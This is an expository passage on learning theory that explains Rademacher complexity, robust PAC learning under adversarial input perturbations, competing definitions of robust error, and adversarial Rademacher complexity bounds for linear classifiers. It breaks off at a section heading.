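# Adversarial Rademacher complexity, and why learning a clean distribution need not mean learning it robustly

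## Learning from a sample, and what changes when test points can be moved

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will also hold for new cases. One of its tools, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a family of predictors can match random noise. This gives a bound on how much a predictor's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples. Adversarial Rademacher complexity gives the same kind of bound when an adversary may alter each new input before the predictor classifies it. The two complexities can differ greatly, so a family that is easy to learn from unaltered data need not be easy to learn robustly, at least by the usual method of picking the predictor that best fits the sample.

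According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the field began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s with the support vector machine, a method for separating two classes of data. The field's best-studied problem is binary classification, which is also the subject of almost everything below.

### Examples, loss and risk

A learner receives n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label, either −1 or +1. The examples come independently from a probability distribution D over input-label pairs, called the *clean distribution*. The learner does not know D, and the theory assumes nothing about its shape. Labels may be partly random. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example of guessing a person's sex from their height, if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any rule will be wrong at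 that height at least 40% of the time.

The assumption of independence is reasonable for handwritten digits from many different writers, but it fails for chemical compounds that researchers selected by hand for testing. Another assumption is that D stays fixed, so the predictor's later inputs come from the same source as the training examples. An adversary who alters inputs at test time breaks this second assumption.

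A *loss* function assigns each prediction a number that measures how bad it is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* R(h) of a predictor h is its expected loss on a random example from D, and the *empirical risk* R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. The learner can compute only the empirical risk. A predictor generalizes well when the two risks are close, even if both are high. For example, a predictor that is wrong half the time on both training examples and new ones generalizes perfectly.

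The learner also needs a *hypothesis class* H, the set of predictors it is compared with, such as all straight-line boundaries in the plane or all neural networks of a given architecture. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) chooses the member of H with the lowest empirical risk.

Whether ERM works depends on the size of H. If a predictor h is fixed in advance, the probability that R̂(h) differs from R(h) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), by the Chernoff bound. About 1,060 examples are then enough to bring R̂(h) within 0.05 of R(h) with probability at least 99%. But ERM chooses the predictor with the lowest error on the sample, and among many predictors some will have a low error by luck. If H has a thousand members, adding up their failure probabilities gives a bound that holds for all of them together, and the number of examples required rises to about 2,440. That increase is modest,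 but the same sum is useless for an infinite class.

What ERM needs is *uniform convergence*: as n grows, the largest gap |R(h) − R̂(h)| over all h in H must shrink to zero. To see why this is enough, let ĥ be the predictor that ERM picks and h* the best one in H. Then

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because ĥ minimizes R̂. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap, so the risk of ERM exceeds the best risk in H by at most twice that gap. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that uniform convergence is also necessary for ERM over H to be consistent, meaning that its risk reliably approaches the best risk in H as the sample grows.

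### Which classes are learnable

The standard definition of successful learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A class H is PAC learnable if there is a learning rule such that, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, some sample size n works for every distribution D. Given n points drawn from D, the rule must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a predictor whose risk exceeds the lowest risk in H by at most ε. This definition is called "distribution-free" because the same n must work for all distributions. Results about a particular D, such as two Gaussian clouds of points, don't have to meet this requirement and can differ from distribution-free results.

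The definition just given is *agnostic* because it does not assume that H contains a good predictor. In the *realizable* setting, some member of H has zero risk, and the learner only has to bring its own risk below ε. A *proper* learner must output a member of H. An *improper* learner may output any predictor, such as a majority vote among three members of H that is not itself in H, but its risk is still compared with that of the best predictor in H.

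Whether a class is PAC learnable depends only on its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that it shatters. A class *shatters* a set of points if its members realize every possible labelling of them. Intervals on the real line, which label points inside + and points outside −, shatter any two points. No interval labels three points +, −, + in order, so the VC dimension is 2. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on a common line but never shatter four, so their VC dimension is 3. For hyperplanes in d-dimensional space, it is d + 1. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, the classifiers that label a number by the sign of a sine wave have one parameter, the frequency, but infinite VC dimension.

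The VC dimension matters because it limits how many ways a class of predictors can label a sample. Predictors that give the same labels to all n points are indistinguishable on that sample, so even an infinite class behaves like a finite one with at most 2ⁿ members. If the VC dimension is d, a combinatorial lemma lowers this limit to (en/d)ᵈ once n is at least d. For lines in the plane, where d = 3, 100 points have at most about 744,000 labellings out of roughly 10³⁰. This polynomial growth is slow enough for the sum of failure probabilities to vanish as n increases.

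A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, and in that case ERM, a proper rule, learns it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) start from this characterization in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. The optimal sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use these rates as benchmarks for the number of samples that robust learning requires.

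### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension ignores the data. A finer measure asks how well a class can fit noise on the sample actually in hand. Let G be a family of real-valued functions, let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a sample, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of G on S is

Rad_S(G) = E_σ [ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

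For each draw of the signs, we find the function that correlates with them best, then average that correlation over all draws.

A class of two functions on two points is small enough to work out by hand. Let h₁ take the values (+1, +1) and h₂ the values (+1, −1). The four possible sign patterns are equally likely.

| Signs (σ₁, σ₂) | Correlation with h₁ | Correlation with h₂ | Larger of the two |
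|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1/2. With h₁ alone the complexity would be 0, because a fixed function's agreements and disagreements with the signs cancel on average. If all four labellings of the two points were available, it would be 1, because each sign pattern would have a function that matches it exactly. The value here is 1/2 because the two functions agree on the first point, so choosing between them can only help match the second sign.

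Bounds on risk use the complexity of the loss class, the family of the predictors' losses. Under the 0-1 loss, the loss of h at (x, y) equals (1 − y·h(x))/2, so the loss class has exactly half the complexity of H. In the example, if both true labels are +1, the loss vectors are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the same calculation gives a complexity of 1/4.

VC dimension can be used to bound Rademacher complexity. For predictors with values ±1, the complexity averaged over samples is at most √(2·log N/n), where N is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on n points. With VC dimension 10 and 10,000 examples, this bound and the lemma above give a complexity of at most about 0.13. The actual figure may be much smaller if the data are benign, but it can be hard to compute because finding the best match for a given sign pattern amounts to running ERM on random labels.

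Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. The form now standard appears in Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2012), in the chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* of their textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning*. They state it for losses between 0 and 1, and rescaling extends it to losses between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every h in H satisfies

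R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad_S(L) + 3C·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where L is the class of losses of the predictors in H. The last term covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample. For C = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 it is about 0.04. The complexity term is usually the one in dispute. It is also hard to avoid if one wants uniform convergence, because, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out, a reversed version of the proof bounds the largest gap from below by a quantity of the same order.

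### The ghost sample

The proof in Mohri and colleagues shows why random signs are related to error on new data, and one of its steps matters for everything that follows.

Let Φ be the largest amount, over all losses g in L, by which the true mean of g exceeds its average on the sample S. Replacing one example changes Φ by at most C/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, Φ is close to its expected value with high probability. It remains to bound that expected value.

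The obstacle is the true mean, which depends on the unknown D. The proof replaces it with an average over a second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ), independent of the first and from the same distribution. Nobody ever collects this sample, hence its name, the *ghost sample*. Since S′ comes from D, the true mean of g is the expected average of g on S′. Moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so the expected value of Φ is at most the expected value of

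sup over g in L of (1/n) Σᵢ (g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ)).

Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from D, swapping them does not change their joint distribution or the expected value of the whole expression, but it flips the sign of the i-th term. Multiplying each term by a sign σᵢ chosen by a coin toss therefore does not change the expected value either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes each sign as determining which point of the pair belongs to which sample. Separating the S′ part of the sum from the S part leaves two copies of the Rademacher complexity, which explains the factor 2 in the bound. A second application of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the complexity averaged over samples with the complexity on S itself. The first application contributes one deviation term and the second contributes two, which gives the factor 3.

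The exchange works only because both points come from the same distribution. Suppose the training sample comes from D and the test points from another distribution D′. A ghost sample from D′ would have the right mean, but swapping zᵢ with z′ᵢ would put a D′ point into the training sample and a D point into the test sample. That could change the expected value, so we could no longer introduce the random signs. We can still get a bound by adding the largest difference between the mean of a loss under D′ and its mean under D. But the Rademacher complexity on a sample from D does not limit that difference, which may stay large however many examples the learner collects.

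### Moving the test points

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a predictor gets it wrong. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, sketch the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels it a wombat after almost imperceptible noise is added. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' largely linear behaviour and derived a fast way to generate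 adversarial examples. They then trained on these examples, an early form of *adversarial training*, and lowered one network's test error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had studied test-time attacks before 2013, and have since extended them to speech recognition and, through adversarial prompts, to language models. Stronger attacks defeated many proposed defences. Hanneke and Shaeiri judge that adversarial training has arguably had the greatest practical success.

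As in the classical setting, the learner receives n clean examples from D and chooses a predictor h. A fresh example (x, y) is then drawn from D, and an adversary who knows h replaces x with any point in a *perturbation set* U(x). The label y stays the same. The learner knows the map U in advance. For images, U(x) commonly contains every picture in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small radius. Most papers call this radius ε, but Hanneke and Shaeiri use ρ, which avoids a clash with the accuracy ε of PAC learning. This setting models attacks on a finished predictor, unlike data poisoning, in which the adversary corrupts the training examples.

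The *robust loss* of h at (x, y) is the largest loss that h suffers anywhere in U(x). Under the 0-1 loss it is 1 as soon as a single point of U(x) receives the wrong label. The *robust risk* is the expected robust loss over D:

R_U(h) = E over (x, y) from D of [ sup over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y) ].

*Robust empirical risk minimization* (RERM) chooses the h in H with the smallest average robust loss on the training sample. Adversarial training approximates RERM, typically by alternating between finding perturbations of the training points that raise the loss and updating the network to lower the loss on those perturbed points.

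An example on the real line shows how RERM differs from ERM. Half of the examples lie at −1 with label −1, and half at +1 with label +1. The hypothesis class H consists of thresholds, which predict +1 at or above some number t and −1 below it. Both t = 0 and t = 0.8 give zero clean risk, so ERM may return either. If an adversary can move points by up to 0.5, t = 0 still makes no mistakes, but t = 0.8 has robust risk 1/2 because the adversary can shift the input +1 to 0.5, where the predictor errs. RERM can detect this difference on the training sample because it evaluates each predictor throughout the interval around every example. If the radius grows to 1.2, the intervals around −1 and +1 overlap, and no predictor can be right for both labels in the overlap. The distribution is then still realizable in the clean sense but not in the robust sense, which is a stronger assumption because it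 requires some member of H to have zero *robust* risk.

Montasser and colleagues define robust PAC learnability by replacing R with R_U. For every distribution, the learner must find a predictor whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. If U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary definition, so a guarantee that holds for every U requires at least as many examples as ordinary PAC learning.

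The classical bound still holds for robust risk if it uses the complexity of the *robust loss class*, the set of robust-loss functions of all predictors in H. This is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. The proof carries over because the robust loss is still a function of a clean example (x, y), so the training sample and the ghost sample can both consist of clean examples from D, and their pairs can again be exchanged. However, the simple link between the complexity of H and that of its loss class no longer holds. The clean 0-1 loss at (x, y) depends on h only through h(x), which is why the loss class had exactly half the complexity of H. The robust loss depends on the values of h throughout U(x), including points that may never appear in a sample from D, and a low complexity of H on the sample does not directly control those values.

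In the classical setting, finite VC dimension ensures that training averages converge uniformly, that a proper learner succeeds, and that the required number of examples is roughly proportional to the dimension. Early experiments gave reason to doubt that these guarantees would all hold under attack, since networks that had learned to resist perturbations of their training images often failed on perturbed test images. If H is learnable under the clean loss, do averages of the robust loss still converge uniformly to the robust risk? If they do not, can RERM or some other proper learner still succeed, or does robust learning require a predictor from outside H? How many more examples does robust learning take?

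## The argument from regions the clean distribution never samples

A short argument suggests that no amount of clean data can make a predictor robust. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clean examples constrain a predictor only where the clean distribution has mass.
2. An adversary can move test points out of that region.
3. Two predictors that agree on all clean data may disagree outside it.
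4. Clean data therefore cannot settle how a predictor behaves under attack.

The premises are close to true, and they explain how a predictor with no clean error can fail on every attacked input. The conclusion is too strong for the robust loss defined above, in which a perturbed point keeps its original label, but it can be proved under another common definition of robust loss.

### An example in the plane

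Suppose every clean input is a point (x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 0. The size of x₁ is uniform between 1 and 2, both signs are equally likely, and the label is the sign of x₁. The hypothesis class contains one predictor for each real number k:

h_k(x) = sign(x₁ + k·x₂).

The boundary of h_k is a line through the origin that is vertical for k = 0 and tilts towards the horizontal axis, where the data lie, as k grows. On clean inputs the term k·x₂ vanishes, so every h_k has clean risk 0, and we cannot distinguish them with a clean test set of any size.

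Now let an adversary change each coordinate by up to 0.1. Against a positive input, the best attack lowers x₁ by 0.1 and moves x₂ by 0.1 in whichever direction reduces k·x₂. The score falls to x₁ − 0.1 − 0.1|k|. By symmetry, the adversary succeeds whenever |x₁| is below 0.1(1 + |k|), so the robust risk is

R_U(h_k) = (|k| − 9)/10, cut off at 0 and 1.

For k = 0, the robust risk is 0. For k = 14, the adversary defeats every input with |x₁| below 1.5, which is half of them. For k = 20, the cutoff is 2.1 and the robust risk is 1. ERM may return the hypothesis for any of these three values of k.

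RERM, which uses the perturbation set, does much better than ERM with the same clean sample. Let m be the smallest |x₁| among the n training points. Since h₀ has zero robust loss on the sample, RERM must also return some k with zero robust loss there, so 0.1(1 + |k|) is at most m. Its robust risk is then at most m − 1. This risk can exceed ε only if every training point has |x₁| above 1 + ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 90 examples, RERM has robust risk below 0.05 with probability at least 99%, however it breaks ties, while ERM has no such guarantee even with 90 million examples.

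So low clean risk does not imply low robust risk, yet this problem is easy to learn robustly. (The robust losses are just thresholds on |x₁|, a very simple class.)

### How far the premises hold

Clean loss depends only on a predictor's values where D has mass, but the hypothesis class may tie those values to its values elsewhere. If a threshold on the real line correctly labels −1 as negative and +1 as positive, its labels for everything below −1 and above +1 are also fixed, even if no example ever falls there. Only a class flexible enough to vary its predictors' values where D has no mass leaves those values open for an adversary to exploit.

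Whether an adversary can leave the region of clean data depends on D. Images are commonly thought to lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel values. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 do in CIFAR-10. Real images don't lie exactly in the subspace those directions span, because 5% of the variance is outside it, but they hardly vary in most directions. The uniform distribution over strings of n bits is at the other extreme. It gives every string positive probability, so an adversary can never leave its support, and the argument must then be about regions so rare that a sample of feasible size contains nothing from them.

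The class may contain predictors that disagree off the clean data, but this does not show that training will select a bad one. Melamed and colleagues proved that training can do so for networks with one hidden layer when the data lie exactly in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes each neuron's incoming weights by multiples of the training inputs, so if all inputs lie in the subspace, the part of the weights orthogonal to it keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on clean inputs, but it does affect the output when an input is pushed off the subspace. In the planar example, a linear predictor trained by gradient descent has the same defect, because the gradient for the weight on x₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always 0 in the training data.

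The effect can be large. Suppose the input has d coordinates, ℓ directions are orthogonal to the data, and a fraction p of the neurons is active at some clean point. Then, with high probability, the gradient in the orthogonal directions has length at least √(pℓ/(2d)), or about 0.35 if p and ℓ/d are both one half. Under further conditions, a perturbation much shorter than the input flips the prediction, and the same perturbation works for many inputs. One of those conditions is severe, because ℓ must be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), where m is the number of neurons. With inputs the size of CIFAR-10's, a network with only ten neurons already violates it. The theorem therefore shows how such perturbations can arise, but it doesn't apply to image classifiers of practical size.

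Melamed and colleagues also found two remedies, smaller initial weights and an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the network's weights. In the planar example, the penalty shrinks the idle weight on x₂, and therefore k, towards 0. It can be applied without knowing the perturbation set.

### Three definitions of robust error

To define the correct label at a point that D never produces, we need a *true concept* c, a function that labels every point correctly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the prediction h(z) at the moved point z. All the names in the left-hand column below except the last come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2021), by Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell.

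| Definition | The adversary succeeds if some z in U(x) has | Name in Diochnos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-in-the-ball | h(z) ≠ c(x) | Corrupted instance |
| Exact-in-the-ball | h(z) ≠ c(z) | Error region |
| Prediction change | h(z) ≠ h(x) | Prediction change |

The robust loss defined earlier uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, with the observed label y in place of c(x). All three definitions agree if h is right on every clean input and c never changes within U(x). This holds in the planar example if the true concept is sign(x₁) everywhere.

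But suppose the true concept is sign(x₁ + 20·x₂). The clean examples are unchanged. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, h₀ still has robust risk 0 and h₂₀ still has 1. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, h₂₀ now has robust risk 0 because it is right at every point of the plane, and h₀ has 1 because it is wrong somewhere near every clean input. No clean sample can be used to tell which concept is true, so a learner that must be exact can only guess.

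Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, by contrast, an example (x, +1) fixes the correct label at every z in U(x), even if D could never produce z. A learner can label all of U(x) +1 and train on it, as RERM does. At test time, the adversary can still reach some points that lie outside U(x) for every training point x, and a predictor from a flexible class may be wrong there. The complexity of the robust loss class addresses this generalization from the training balls to new ones. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that proofs that label the surroundings of each example this way do not carry over to the exact-in-the-ball definition, where c may take the other value at some of those points.

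The constant-in-the-ball definition is convenient, but under it the true concept can have high robust risk. For example, a parity function indicates whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping one of those bits always changes the answer, so the true concept has robust risk 1 against a single flip. Under the uniform distribution, a predictor that ignores its input has robust risk of only 1/2. Under the same conditions, an AND of three bits has robust risk 1/2 when it is the true concept, while the predictor that always answers 0 has robust risk 1/8.

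Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the true concept c always has zero error, but a learner cannot compute this error from the sample alone because it depends on the values of c at unsampled points. The definition that counts any change of prediction as an error requires no labels, so every constant predictor has zero error under it, even if its predictions are wrong.

The choice matters little for images and imperceptible noise, since the noise doesn't change what a picture shows. It matters a great deal for *monotone conjunctions*, functions on bit strings that output 1 exactly when all the bits in some chosen set are 1. Diochnos and colleagues computed how many flips an adversary needs on average when inputs are uniform. Suppose a learner outputs a conjunction of 100 variables and the true one has 5. The adversary needs 50 flips on average to change the prediction, which makes the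 learner look very robust, but at most 6 to reach an input where the prediction is wrong. The mismatch arises in practice because a standard algorithm for this class starts with all the variables and removes only those that the examples rule out.

### One flipped bit

Gourdeau and colleagues use the exact-in-the-ball definition on strings of n bits, where the adversary may flip up to ρ bits. For every target concept in the class and every distribution, the learner must reach low robust risk with a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target. The learner may be improper and have unlimited computing power. A class is *trivial* if it has at most two functions, and these differ at every point, so that one example identifies the target. They prove that only trivial classes are learnable in this sense, even if ρ = 1.

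The core of the proof needs only two concepts, c₁, which returns the first bit of the input, and c₂, which returns the second. In the input distribution, the first two bits are always equal and all other bits are fair coin tosses. A coin toss decides whether c₁ or c₂ is the true concept, and the learner can draw any number of examples.

Both concepts give every example the same label, so the sample contains no information about the coin toss. Yet from any clean input the adversary can flip the first bit, after which c₁ and c₂ disagree. Whatever the learner's predictor h answers at that point, it contradicts one of them. Writing R(h, c) for the exact-in-the-ball risk of h when c is the true concept, this gives

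R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂) ≥ R(c₁, c₂) = 1.

The learner's choice of h cannot depend on which concept the coin picked, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/2. The same bound therefore holds for at least one of the two targets, however many examples the learner sees. An ordinary learner can return either concept and get clean risk 0.

Any non-trivial class contains two concepts that agree at one string and disagree at another. If we walk from the first string to the second by flipping one bit at a time, we reach a string z where the concepts agree but the next flip makes them disagree. Under the distribution, each bit that matters to either concept takes its value in z, except with a probability η smaller than any inverse polynomial in n, and the remaining bits are independent and uniform. Every point in a sample of polynomial size will probably match z on all the relevant bits, so both concepts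 give the sample the same labels. A test point will probably match z on those bits too, and one flip then makes the concepts disagree. This distribution gives every string some probability, so a sample of exponential size could distinguish the concepts, whereas no sample could in the version with two equal bits.

The theorem does not contradict the result of Montasser and colleagues that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, because they used the constant-in-the-ball definition. Under that definition, the class of functions that return a single bit of the input is easy to learn. The adversary can always flip that bit, so every function in the class has robust risk 1, and any learner does at least as well as the best of them.

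More informative data can help. A learner that can ask for the label of any string can identify a monotone conjunction exactly, by starting from the string of all ones and setting each bit to 0 in turn. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) considers a weaker aid, questions about strings near the training examples. The radius of these queries is critical. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the learner may check a hypothesis against the true concept anywhere within λ flips of a training point. If λ is less than ρ, monotone conjunctions still cannot be learned robustly over arbitrary distributions. The proof again uses two concepts. The distribution puts all its probability on the string of zeros, and both conjunctions are 0 everywhere within λ flips of it. They first differ at a distance greater than λ but within the adversary's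 budget of ρ flips.

### When the distribution covers everything

A distribution with two permanently equal bits may seem contrived, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied *log-Lipschitz* distributions, in which flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a fixed factor α. These distributions give every string positive probability, and the uniform distribution is the case α = 1.

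Even under the uniform distribution, the learner still fails to learn monotone conjunctions robustly if the adversary's budget grows faster than log n. Suppose two conjunctions of 40 variables each, with no variables in common, are defined on strings of 1,000 bits. A random string satisfies either given conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. Both will almost certainly be 0 on all of a million examples, so the learner cannot tell which is the target. But slightly more than half of all strings already have at least 20 of the 40 ones needed for the second conjunction. By flipping up to 20 bits, the adversary can satisfy the second conjunction while leaving the first unsatisfied. If a coin toss decides the target, the learner's expected robust risk is therefore above 1/4, while the predictor that always outputs 0 has a clean risk below one in a trillion.

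Learning succeeds against an adversary with a budget of order log n for every log-Lipschitz class of distributions with a fixed α. An earlier version under the same title (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gave a direct proof using the standard algorithm described above, which deletes a variable whenever it is 0 in a positive example. If the target is short, of length about log n, positive examples are common enough that a polynomial sample lets the algorithm delete every superfluous variable and find the target exactly. If the target is long, superfluous variables may remain, but they do little harm. The learned conjunction can differ from the true one only where the true one is 1, and a typical input violates too many of the true conjunction's conditions for a few flips to satisfy them all.

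The 2021 version extends this to 1-decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules that each test one bit, and to some richer lists. Because 1-decision lists include monotone conjunctions, their threshold is thus logarithmic, with learning from polynomially many examples possible below it and impossible above it. Gourdeau and colleagues describe its location as an artefact of requiring polynomial sample sizes, but a polynomial sample size can still be impractical. With uniform inputs, n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the constants in the 2019 proof give a sample size of more than 10²⁹. Parity functions have no threshold, because under these distributions a learner can identify them exactly and is then right at every point.

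An adversary with a larger budget can magnify even a small clean error. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for *any* classifier with a clean error of 1% on uniform bit strings of length n, about 1.17√n flips raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to 50%, which is 117 flips for 10,000 bits. Their proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a set of strings can grow when we add all strings within a given number of flips. They acknowledge that natural images are very different from uniform bit strings.

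### Assumptions that reach beyond the sample

Defenders of learning from clean data can reply that people extrapolate to unsampled regions all the time, and that some assumption always justifies it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) develops this reply for *sparse* hypotheses, which use only a few of the available features. It starts from Nelson Goodman's riddle about the word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". But the grue hypothesis depends on the date as well as the stone, so a preference for fewer features rules it out.

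Let f be the true concept, let both f and the learned hypothesis h use at most s of n features, and let d be the VC dimension of the functions allowed on any s features. Aaronson and colleagues showed that a number of examples of order

((d + s·log n)/ε)·log(1/(δε))

is enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Every s-sparse h that fits the training sample perfectly has error at most ε on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by f or h. The other features may change arbitrarily. The proof is short: neither f nor h looks at those features, so the probability that they disagree stays the same.

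The match must include the features that h uses. If the true concept is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training, then the hypothesis "x₁ XOR x₂", which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, fits the sample perfectly. This hypothesis is wrong whenever x₂ is 1 at test time. A version of the theorem for low-dimensional subspaces does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

This also applies to an adversary, because the guarantee covers all permitted test distributions at once, including one chosen after seeing h. In the planar example, h₀ is the only member of the class that uses a single feature, so a learner restricted to one feature must pick it. The theorem then covers any change in x₂, however large, but not the adversary's small moves in x₁, which alter the distribution of the relevant feature. Those moves happen to be harmless here because the data lie far enough from the boundary.

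Sparsity alone does not exempt the learner from the theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues either. Their two concepts, which return the first bit and the second bit, each depend on only one bit, the fewest possible for a non-constant function. The adversary succeeds by breaking the link between two relevant features, a change that Aaronson and colleagues exclude. Their result therefore depends on a joint assumption about the concept and the adversary, namely that the adversary may change only features that neither the concept nor the hypothesis uses.

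An experiment with American census data suggests that sparsity can also help under ordinary, non-adversarial shifts. Aaronson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them on Texans. Balanced accuracy in Texas was 86.8% when the classifier used about 100 of the 711 input columns and 77.3% when it used about 700, while accuracy on held-out Californians stayed near 87.6%. They present this as an association because they could not check the theorem's condition on the joint distribution of the relevant features.

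### Five claims under one sentence

"Clean learnability does not imply adversarial learnability" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own answer.

- A predictor with low clean risk can have high robust risk. The planar example proves this, and it concerns single predictors, whatever procedure found them.
- Averages of the robust loss can fail to converge uniformly over a class, even though averages of the clean loss do. This depends on the complexity of the robust loss class.
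- Every proper learner can fail on a class that is learnable from clean data. Hanneke and Shaeiri recall that this happens for a certain class of VC dimension one.
- Every learner can fail, including improper ones. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition this is true of all non-trivial classes on bit strings, if the sample must be polynomial. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition it is false for every class of finite VC dimension, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, showed that a sample size linear in that dimension is enough.
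- Robust learning can take many more examples than clean learning on one fixed distribution, a question that distribution-free rates do not settle.

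## Adversarial Rademacher complexity defined and computed for linear classifiers

How fast averages of the robust loss approach the robust risk depends on the size of the robust loss class. In 2018, Yin and colleagues proposed measuring that size by its Rademacher complexity. Khim and Loh (2019) independently proposed the same measure in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, first circulated in 2018. Both groups computed this complexity for linear classifiers, where the adversary's best attack has a simple formula.

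### The maximum inside the sum

Write L_U for the robust loss class of H. Its empirical Rademacher complexity on a clean sample S is

Rad_S(L_U) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ · max over z in U(xᵢ) of loss(h(z), yᵢ) ].

For each draw of the signs, we choose a predictor, and then the adversary moves each xᵢ to the point where that predictor does worst. The adversary raises the loss at every example, even when σᵢ = −1 and a low loss would match the sign better.

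The worst perturbation of an input depends on the predictor, so adversarial Rademacher complexity is not the ordinary complexity of H on a single attacked sample. In the planar example, the adversary lowers x₂ at a positive input to make the predictor with k = 20 misclassify it, and raises x₂ to do the same to the predictor with k = −20.

The classical bound applies unchanged to this class, with the average robust loss on the sample as the training term. The bound's last term does not depend on the adversary, so an attack can weaken the guarantee only by raising the training loss or the complexity.

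Khim and Loh reach the same result by changing the predictor instead of the loss. Their *supremum transform* turns a real-valued predictor f into a function Ψf of both input and label, where Ψf(x, y) is the value of f at the point of U(x) that is worst for y. The ordinary loss of Ψf equals the robust loss of f, so standard techniques for bounding complexity apply to the transformed class.

### From losses to margins

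Most classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) and predict its sign. The *margin* of f at an example is y·f(x), which is positive if the prediction is right and large if the score is also far from zero. When the loss never rises as the margin grows, the adversary maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible. The robust loss is then the loss at the *worst-case margin*, the smallest value of y·f(z) for z in U(x). Let M_U be the class of worst-case margins, which are often much easier to work with than the losses.

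The *contraction lemma* of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand links the two. If the loss φ, as a function of the margin, is nowhere steeper than s, then

Rad_S(L_U) ≤ s·Rad_S(M_U).

To see why, we fix every sign except σ₁ and average over σ₁. We can then choose two functions from the class, g for σ₁ = +1 and g′ for σ₁ = −1, and the first example contributes φ(g(z₁)) − φ(g′(z₁)), which is at most s·|g(z₁) − g′(z₁)|. The other terms are symmetric in g and g′, so we can swap the two functions whenever the difference is negative and drop the absolute value. This leaves the original expression with φ replaced by multiplication by s. Repeating the step for each example proves the lemma.

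The 0-1 loss jumps at margin 0, so no finite s works for it. The usual substitute is the *ramp loss*, which is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin γ, and stays there. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and its steepest slope is 1/γ. For a γ fixed in advance, the robust 0-1 risk of every predictor is therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(share of training examples with worst-case margin below γ) + (2/γ)·Rad_S(M_U) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

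A predictor that beats the adversary comfortably on the training sample allows a large γ, which shrinks the complexity term.

### The planar class

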